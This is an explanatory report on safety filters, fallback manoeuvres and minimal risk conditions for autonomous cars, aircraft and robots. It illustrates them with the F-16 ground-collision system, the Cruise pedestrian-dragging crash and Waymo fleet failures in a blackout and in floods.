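If the planner commands a constant speed when the car is 50 metres away, the filter brakes at 1 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. While *h* is zero or positive, the limit never requires more than full braking, so the car always has a permitted command. A larger *k* delays the intervention. With *k* = 2, a car at 20 m/s can hold its speed until it is 43.3 metres away, but must then brake more sharply.

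The distance *d* cannot serve as the barrier function by itself because its rate of change, −*v*, doesn't contain the command *u*, so the condition would put no limit on *u*. The formula assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts at intervals needs extra margin.

Each obstacle adds a limit on the robot's commands, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the original. The Robotarium, a laboratory where people can run their code on real robots over the internet, uses this method to prevent collisions, so its staff don't have to verify every program that users submit. The robots' simple motion model made a suitable barrier function easy to find, but Hsu and colleagues report that no method finds one reliably for complex machines.

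### Disturbances and uncertain measurements

This filter would fail on the slope from the earlier example. At 33.3 metres, the car would have to brake at 7 m/s² to offset the slope and still satisfy the condition, but its brakes can reach only 6 m/s². Engineers can fix this by replacing 6 with 5 in the formula for *h*, which shrinks the safe set, and subtracting the slope's 1 m/s² from the permitted acceleration.

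Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the measured distance may be 3 metres too long and the measured speed 1 m/s too low, the filter has to treat a reading of 50 metres and 20 m/s as 47 metres and 21 m/s. The table applies both corrections to a car with a measured speed of 20 m/s.

| What the filter allows for | Shortest safe distance | Limit at a measured 60 m | Limit at a measured 50 m |
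|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33.3 m | 2.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| Slope | 40.0 m | −1.0 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| Measurement errors | 39.8 m | −0.2 m/s² | −3.1 m/s² |
| Both | 47.1 m | −2.9 m/s² | −5.3 m/s² |

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally assumes that the controller knows the exact state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids this assumption by analysing a controller whose rule is already fixed under worst-case measurement errors. One case was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s while a neural network estimated its position and heading from simulated camera images. Straying 10 metres from the centreline counted as a failure.

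The set of safe starting states shrank as the researchers allowed larger errors. An aircraft that started on the centreline was certain to stay on the runway for 20 seconds if every error stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors in the test images. When the bounds covered 99.7%, the worst combination of errors could take it off the runway, though other controller settings still kept it safe. Even with the 99.68% bounds, a 20-second run at ten images a second would include about 0.6 errors outside them on average. One such error might be harmless, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

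The other case was a lunar rover that drives in the dark to save energy. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres a second in each direction until the rover turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely leave its headlights off from each state. They also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but these missed many of the unsafe states they found using the game.

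### A filter that takes over from fighter pilots

F-16 fighter aircraft have carried a safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. It is a form of Simplex in which the pilot is the primary controller and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

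In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at almost 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that pilots probably would after a single needless pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the student's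 average rate of descent, an aircraft loses about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The filter can also cause harm. A navigation fault, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and does not activate if a system it relies on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and refuelling.

The 2016 rescue is good evidence that a filter can work when the primary controller has failed completely, though one success cannot show how often the filter fails. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a robotaxi's filter. The ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it, whereas a robotaxi has to detect most obstacles with its own sensors.

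### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A delivery vehicle can avoid every collision and still skip a stop or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a filter that also checks whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Before accepting a command, the filter predicts several steps ahead and checks for missed checkpoints, entry into restricted areas and insufficient fuel. If it finds a problem, a fallback controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

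The researchers inserted faulty mission commands into a motorway simulator and ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission check of the current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission check that looks ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

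Simplex could not detect any of these faults because it never checked the mission, so the comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Detecting faults in the current state did not improve the completion rate, apparently because the alarms came too late.

The look-ahead filter also rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands when there were no faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures appear to come from only six runs per setting, so they are very uncertain.

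Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs. In all of them, the fallback controller took over but could not save the mission, and in 24 the vehicle also broke its driving-safety limits. They conclude that recovery was a bigger weakness than detection, although detection was late or absent in nine runs. The driving failures also show why the backup check in Simplex matters. The mission filter predicted the results of the proposed command, but did not first establish that the fallback controller could keep the vehicle safe.

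### Excessive caution

A safety filter that prepares for the worst behaviour by everyone nearby can make a machine useless. If a car's filter assumed that any pedestrian could step in front of it at any instant, the car would have to slow almost to a standstill beside every person on the pavement. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues mention early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and took the next exit instead.

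Filters can use traffic rules or a person's recent movements to rule out unlikely behaviour. This gives the machine more freedom, but the guarantee fails if someone does what the filter ruled out. Designers can also make the planner account for the filter, so that it can move away from a drifting car early and gently, before the filter has to intervene. This doesn't change the filter's guarantee.

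### Hidden and missed obstacles

A filter can account for obstacles it cannot detect if it tracks which areas are hidden. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot avoids collisions in an unmapped, stationary environment if it can always stop within the space it has already identified as free. A car that can see 30 metres around a bend would have to stay below 19 m/s, assuming it can brake immediately at 6 m/s². If an obstacle could approach at 5 m/s, the limit falls to about 14.6 m/s.

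This protection fails if perception software marks occupied space as free. For example, when the software misses a chain across a car park entrance, the filter calculates a safe stopping distance to whatever lies beyond it and lets the car drive into the chain. The filter needs another source of information, or an error bound that covers objects the software misses entirely, because better braking rules cannot correct this error.

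### When no command passes the check

Sometimes every available command violates the filter's condition. For example, a child may run out 30 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 20 m/s and needs more than 30 metres to stop. The barrier condition then requires braking at 7 m/s², which is more than the car can achieve.

Measurement uncertainty can have the same effect even when the car is safe. Suppose the readings happen to be exact and an obstacle is 38 metres away, far enough for the car to stop with 4.7 metres to spare. With the error bounds used earlier, the filter must still allow for a distance of 35 metres and a speed of 21 m/s. The car would then need 36.75 metres to stop, so no command satisfies the condition for that state. Lin and colleagues note that some barrier functions designed for uncertain measurements do not exist when the error bound is too large. Versions from 2025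 reduce the problem but don't remove it.

Separate filters can also conflict. If a drone is about to both hit the ground and cross a virtual boundary, the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it over the boundary. One design deals with the most urgent danger first and accepts the other violation. A combined filter can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that it takes much more time and money to develop.

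Engineers therefore have to give the filter a default action for these cases. For the car approaching the child, full braking would reduce the speed at impact from 20 m/s to about 6 m/s. The action that returns a machine to its safe set soonest does not always do the least damage, so the filter may need a different rule that minimises harm when a collision is unavoidable.

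## What should the machine do when it cannot continue safely?

A safety filter corrects individual commands so that a trip can continue. Sometimes the trip has to end because a sensor has failed, the road ahead has flooded or the car has hit something. For a road vehicle, the usual fallback is then to stop, but some places are dangerous to stop in, and a damaged car may be unable to reach a safer one.

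### What the standards require

Most safety plans aim for a minimal risk condition (MRC), a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term and its definition come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, as quoted by Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is the movement that takes the vehicle from normal operation to that condition.

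The risk that remains in a minimal risk condition (MRC) need not be objectively minimal, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Brettin and colleagues likewise distinguish an MRC from a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a car stopped at night in the fast lane of a motorway may be in an MRC, but it is not in a safe state.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A second part, which became a project in August 2024, covers stops on the road shoulder. The 2024 standard does not cover how a car should detect a failure or decide to begin a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

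### Four responses

A car's options depend on what still works.

| Response | What must still work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at lower speed or with fewer functions | Everything needed for driving, though not at full performance | A sensor's range has fallen |
| Drive to a safer place | Steering, brakes, power and enough perception to change lanes | One of two power supplies has failed |
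| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering and perception to follow the lane | The car can no longer see the next lane |
| Stop at once | Brakes | The car can no longer see the road |

The car can reasonably continue if it keeps to conditions that its remaining equipment can handle. Suppose a fault cuts the range at which the car reliably detects obstacles from 80 metres to 30. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within 80 metres when travelling at 28 m/s, but to stop within 30 metres it can travel no faster than about 16 m/s (58 km/h). It could finish a trip on city streets but would have to leave the motorway.

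The table ranks the responses by the capability they need, which is not always the order of preference. For example, a car that has just hit a pedestrian should stop at once and stay there, even if it is still fully working.

### Faults that leave no time to shut down

When a lift develops a fault, it can cut its motor, clamp its brakes and wait. Engineers call such a system fail-safe because it can stop working without becoming dangerous. A car travelling at 30 m/s cannot safely switch off. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, and the car's steering, brakes, power supply and some of its perception have to work throughout. A system is fail-operational if it keeps working at full performance after a fault, and fail-degraded if it keeps working safely at reduced performance.

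Both need a spare for every part that the manoeuvre relies on, and a way to tell which part has failed. A dead power supply is easy to identify, so one spare may be enough. A computer that gives wrong answers is harder to identify, because comparing it with a second computer shows only that they disagree, not which is wrong. Designers can add a third computer and follow the majority, or give each computer its own checks so that a faulty one switches itself off.

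Like the monitors described earlier, spares help much less if they fail for the same reason as the part they back up. Suppose a power supply fails on one trip in 10,000, and 1% of failures come from a cause that affects every supply of that design, such as overheating. Two supplies then both fail on about one trip in a million, instead of one in 100 million if failures were independent, and adding a third identical supply barely lowers the risk. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) therefore recommends spares of a different design where appropriate. It cites the nuclear industry, which found that adding more components was not enough to make failures of vital safety systems extremely rare.

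After one power supply fails, the car may drive normally on the other, but a second failure would leave it without power. It should therefore look for a safe place to stop while it can still reach one.

### Keeping an escape route open

A car that waits until something goes wrong to look for an escape may not have one. Contingency planning avoids this by preparing for several possible futures at once. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proactive version in which the plan is shaped like a tree. The trunk covers the next moments, when the car cannot yet tell which future it is in, and each branch is a plan for one of the possible futures.

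Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 30 metres from the point where an oncoming car may turn across its path. The other driver's intention should be clear within a second. One planning cycle could go as follows (the figures are invented):

1. The prediction software lists two possibilities. The oncoming car turns, or it waits.
2. The planner tries a trunk in which the car holds its speed for one second. The car would then be 15 metres away but need 18.75 metres to stop, even at its full braking rate of 6 m/s². The planner rejects this trunk because it leaves no safe response to a turn.
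3. It tries a trunk in which the car slows at 2 m/s². After one second the car would be 16 metres away, travelling at 13 m/s, and would need 14.1 metres to stop. It could now respond safely to either possibility, so the planner accepts this plan.
4. The car carries out the first tenth of a second of the plan, takes new measurements and starts the next cycle.

If the oncoming car waits, the autonomous car has lost only 2 m/s and can speed up again. If the oncoming car turns, the autonomous car brakes hard and stops 1.9 metres short. With a planner that held speed until the turn was obvious, the car would reach the crossing point at 6.7 m/s. With one that planned for the worst case, it would brake at 3.75 m/s² from the start and might stop for a driver who was going to wait.

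Branching could also keep a path to the hard shoulder open in case a sensor fails. But Zheng and colleagues find that researchers use it more for the behaviour of other road users, and mostly handle internal faults by switching to a fallback once the car has detected them.

Each possibility adds a branch to calculate, so a planner has to drop some of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the planner could treat another driver's decision as settled once its estimated probability reaches 95%. Even if that estimate is accurate, the planner could be wrong up to one time in twenty, and the vehicle could then have no safe way out.

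### Where stopping adds danger

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit the assumption behind the MRC, that a vehicle is less likely to have an accident if it moves less. This is true only if everyone else can cope with a stationary vehicle. The table compares three places, assuming that an approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², and that a train brakes at 1 m/s².

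| Where the car stops | What others must do to avoid it | Best response if the car can still move |
|---|---|---|
| Live motorway lane | Drivers at 30 m/s must change lanes or stop, which takes 120 metres | Reach the shoulder, if the car can steer reliably |
| Hard shoulder | Drivers must stay in their lanes | Usually stay until help arrives |
| Railway crossing | A train at 28 m/s needs about 390 metres to stop and cannot swerve | Drive off the tracks at once |

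On a city street where traffic moves at 14 m/s, the same driver needs only 37 metres to stop, so stopping in lane is less dangerous there than on a motorway. At a railway crossing, almost any movement off the tracks is better than stopping immediately. A car should therefore not enter a crossing until there is room for it on the other side, and it should keep going if a minor fault appears while it is crossing.

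The danger also depends on how long the car stays stopped. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge MRCs by how often cars enter them, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Suppose a fleet's cars stop in live lanes once every 10,000 miles, for ten minutes each time, with a one in 1,000 chance of a crash in each minute. The stops would then cause about one crash per million miles. That is close to the 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles that the insurers' study found for all of Waymo's driving, so even rare stops can add substantially to a fleet's crash rate if they last long enough.

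A stop can also do harm without causing a crash. Tandon and colleagues describe a robotaxi in Austin in 2026 that stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car. In San Francisco, unplanned stops held up buses, light rail and streetcars. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as their developers intended but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. These examples come from news reports and public records, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand police officers' gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept more guidance from remote staff.

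### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did serious harm by moving when it should have stayed stopped. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the first collision, at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

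An analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, explains why the car moved (Cruise, 2024). The software chose its response based partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side.

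The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response should not have required it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not register that the car had reached an acceptable place to stop. A side camera recorded the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. The car stopped when her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

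Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the harm. Apart from the map error, the harm occurred without a malfunction, which is the kind of harm ISO 21448 covers.

Sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes in its summary that it may not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, citing a page of the same analysis, writes that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked when she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Stopping in that distance from 18.4 miles an hour would have taken steady braking at about 5 m/s² with no delay, or about 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, which is hard but possible on a dry road.

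The Cruise car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise for cars that blocked traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Tandon and colleagues list the crash among failures of stopping, but the car's first stop was correct, and the harm they describe came from its movement afterward.

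Cruise recalled 950 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023) and said that the car would have remained stationary with the new software. It estimated that the old software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so there was only a 5% to 40% chance that the problem would have appeared. NHTSA closed its investigation because the recall addressed the behaviour and Cruise had ceased operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

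### Moving off again

Regulations are vague about what should happen after a car reaches a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin report that EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave this condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. The ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres always requires a person to be involved. Neither covers what to do if the cause remains.

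The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or try to move it slowly to a better place. If a car with faulty steering has stopped in a motorway lane, leaving it there exposes it to fast traffic. But if it moves, it may swerve into the next lane, or the radio connection may fail halfway and leave it somewhere worse. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM, from black ice to interference by a passenger. Some of these also make the operator's job harder, such as a power failure that disables the cameras the operator needs to judge the situation.

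To explore these choices, they drew decision trees for five of the causes in two sessions with up to eight experts. The risk levels they compared are only illustrative, so the work identifies difficult decisions but doesn't establish which option is safer. They conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. They also suggest excluding roads from a car's operational design domain if a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) there would leave the car in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive on them normally. A long tunnel without a shoulder could be one such road.

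### When a remote driver loses the connection

In remote assistance, a distant human advises a vehicle that still drives itself, while in remote driving the human steers and brakes in real time. Some developers propose using remote driving to take cars through places their software cannot handle, such as roadworks. If the connection fails there, the car has only its own software, which was not designed for those conditions.

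The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. In a study that preceded Brettin and colleagues' paper, several of the same researchers simulated this on a city street with another vehicle following. They judged it unsafe because a rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human would. Other researchers propose that the remote driver always keep a clear corridor ahead, long enough for the car to stop in. At 5 m/s, a car that takes half a second to detect the lost connection and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs a corridor of about 6.7 metres. This protects people in front of the car but doesn't reduce the risk of a rear-end collision.

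Brettin and colleagues instead propose to allow remote control only where a dedicated onboard system can perform an MRM without the connection. An operator could guide a car through roadworks, for example, only if this system could bring it to an acceptable stop anywhere along the route. A lost connection would then interrupt the trip without leaving the car uncontrolled, so engineers would not have to prove that a mobile network never fails.

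The proposal limits how far remote control can extend a car's operating range. Stopping the car at roadworks is easier than driving it through the site, but the system must still recognise workers, barriers and trenches. The difficulty of recognising them may be why the developers excluded roadworks. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a worked case but do not measure how well such a system would perform. Their proposal also departs from the ISO standard, which treats the MRM as a function of the main driving system.

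### Robots that fall over without power

An industrial robot arm bolted to the floor can usually cut its power in an emergency. A humanoid robot that did this would fall, perhaps onto someone, so a fallback controller has to keep it balanced while moving it into a stable standing position. This controller fails from some positions, for example if the robot is leaning too far or its arm is next to a shelf. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise these positions.

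The PRISM method first records the robot's states while it performs a task. A simulator then starts an emergency stop from each state and labels the state unsafe if the robot falls or hits something. A neural network learns to predict the label. Most states are easy to classify, so PRISM finds where the network makes the largest errors, labels more states there and retrains the network. During operation, the monitor triggers the fallback controller when its confidence in a safe stop drops below a threshold.

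The test robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. The table compares PRISM with monitors trained on evenly spaced states.

| Test | Training method | Labelled states | Correct on safe states | Correct on unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even spacing, similar amount of data | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
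| Simulation | Even spacing, more data | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even spacing, similar amount of data | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot | Even spacing, more data | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM nearly matched the monitor that had 70% more data. On the real robot, it caught the most unsafe states but also raised the most false alarms. If 35% of states are unsafe, as in the real robot's training data, then in every 1,000 states it would miss about 21 unsafe ones and raise about 195 false alarms. Its average accuracy across safe and unsafe states was 82%, compared with 85% for both alternatives, so its advantage on unsafe states may come partly from flagging more states as unsafe. The real-robot test used only five runs, and its labels came from replaying recorded states in the simulator, so it does not show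 how often the physical robot would have stopped safely.

Results also depended on floor friction. When the researchers raised it beyond its usual range in simulation, accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% because the robot's feet gripped harder and its momentum tipped it over. With a more cautious threshold, the monitor recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the risk reduction required by SIL 2, an industrial safety level. That conclusion is too strong because the figure covers only the monitor's predictions in simulation, not the sensors, the fallback controller or an unfamiliar floor.

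The high share of unsafe states is a problem because someone may press the emergency button at any moment. In most of the simulated failures, the robot was standing still and hit something with its upper body, because the fallback controller took no account of its surroundings. A controller that first moved the arms clear might prevent many of these collisions. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures they found to improve the controller in this way.

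A drone has a similar problem. If it cuts its motors 30 metres up, it hits the ground at about 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Hovering gives it time but uses up the battery, and returning to base requires a working position estimate. Landing immediately uses little charge, but there may be a road or a crowd below. The fallback can also fail, as when the drone software described earlier ignored a command to land. A drone with six or eight rotors may be able to keep flying after losing one.

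The set of states from which a drone can land safely also changes with the weather. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s, needs 15 seconds to descend and has three minutes of charge left. In still air it can reach a landing site 1,650 metres away. Against a headwind of 6 m/s it can reach only 660 metres, so a drone that is 800 metres from its landing site when the wind rises can no longer get there. To land there from 800 metres against that wind, it would have had to turn back with at least 215 seconds of charge left.

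## How have monitoring and fallback worked in robotaxi fleets?

Between December 2025 and December 2026, Waymo's robotaxis stalled in a blackout, ran out of charge in a traffic jam, stopped in a passable lane during a flood and drove into closed freeway lanes. Some cars detected a problem but stopped where they blocked traffic. Others detected a problem and kept driving, or did not detect it. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to separate what the cars detected and did, what people did and what Waymo changed afterwards.

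### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000 cars. The cars could detect the dark lights, and their software treats such junctions as four-way stops, as human drivers should. However, it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

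Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials at a March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some later coverage misreported this as 1,600 stalled cars, which is more than Waymo had in the city. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings, or the reverse, doesn't give a failure rate because the two counts may overlap. A car that waited three minutes and then crossed would be in both.

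San Francisco's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency workers spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed. Waymo suspended service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Tow truck operators spent hours moving other cars. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

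Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage, which also disrupted the city's rail services. It told the state's utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

### How remote assistance runs out of capacity

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote agent, who answers a question or suggests an action. Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 15 m/s, a car travels two to four metres in that time. This delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but it hardly matters when the car is stationary and waiting for advice.

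Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the Event Response Team, a specialised group in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle, so fewer than 70 people at a time could clear a blocked lane remotely.

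Suppose, using invented figures, that cars send 50 requests for help a minute and staff can answer 15. The backlog grows by 35 a minute, so after ten minutes up to 350 cars are waiting. The number may be lower because some cars send more than one request or find a way through without help. If staff answer in order of arrival, a car that asks then will wait about 23 minutes. Even if the power returns at once and new requests fall to five a minute, staff will need another 35 minutes to clear the backlog.

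If each answer takes two minutes, 30 agents can handle 15 requests a minute, and handling 50 would take 100 agents. The company could instead reduce the number of requests. If cars reach 250 dark signals a minute, requesting help at one in twenty instead of one in five would cut requests from 50 a minute to 12.5, which 30 agents can handle.

In ordinary traffic, 30 agents would seem more than enough, because cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a burst pipe. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. On average, ten cars need it at once, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than one in 50,000. In a blackout, however, every car in the area faces the same problem at the same time, and because the cars run similar software, they tend to respond in the same way. If 20% of them need help, 200 cars will need it at once.

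The company would see little sign of this in its usual statistics. One such five-hour event a year would raise the average share of cars needing help from 1% to only about 1.01%. Engineers have to test for it separately, for example by simulating a blackout across the whole fleet.

### Disagreements about the blackout

At first, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular connection between the cars and the remote agents. Waymo's later explanation implies that many requests got through, although the connection may still have been poor in places. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The backlog is consistent with his view, but the cars' software also contributed by determining how often they requested help and where they waited.

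In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith criticises the waiting itself. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better classification if a car simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, and has pushed for the industry's definition to set a minimum standard for that condition. Waymo told reporters that most active trips had ended before the cars returned to depots or pulled over, but Smith's objection concerns the cars that stayed in the road.

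Smith also suspects that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Images from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. If five cars are stuck behind a sixth, answering the five first doesn't help, because they can't move until the sixth does. A system that treats each car separately would not account for this.

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. With fewer checks, cars wait less but make more crossings without remote confirmation. How useful a check is also depends on how good the advice is. All seven operators questioned in an inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) said their cars would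 ignore dangerous remote advice, but the inquiry found that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident cast doubt on this.

Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. At the March hearing, it apologised for the disruption. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo and the city agreed that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

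Koopman said regulators should require "some sort of proof" that Waymo would handle an earthquake properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disable the mobile network all at once, and faster remote agents would not help if the cars could not contact them.

### Stranded on the Fourth of July

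On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them, as Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. One resident spent two hours in the traffic.

A car with an empty battery cannot follow even correct advice, so its fallback has to begin while it still has enough charge to carry it out. If a stationary car used 3 kilowatts (an invented figure) for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, a two-hour jam would use 6 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive perhaps 15 to 20 miles. The jam drains every car in it at once, so requests for tow trucks also arrive together. Operators can know the date and place of a public fireworks show in advance, unlike those of a blackout, so they could keep cars with a low charge away from the area or leave fewer cars there.

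At least two Waymo cars also drove over lit fireworks that evening, and one caught fire. A car might do this because it failed to detect the firework or detected it but classified it as harmless. Better sensing would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

### Two opposite mistakes in floods

In one incident, a Waymo car's monitoring worked but its response was wrong. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

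That day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles. The restriction was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still developing the final one when it filed the report in May.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. This time the cars stopped, but not always in a good place. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

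The stop may have protected the Waymo car, but it shifted some of the risk to people behind it. A camera can detect water but may not show its depth, so a car that avoids all standing water will sometimes stop at a harmless puddle. Vehicles driving safely through the same water are a useful clue to its depth. The November stops happened on city streets, not on faster roads, and the public accounts don't establish whether the changes made after April contributed to them.

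Remote help was slow again. One passenger reported that a car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that they could no longer reach support. Another passenger's car stopped on Fell Street, and three specialists took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports Waymo's account that it tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused service at around 11 a.m. The video of the car on Oak Street dates from about 10:20, so some cars were already stuck before the pause.

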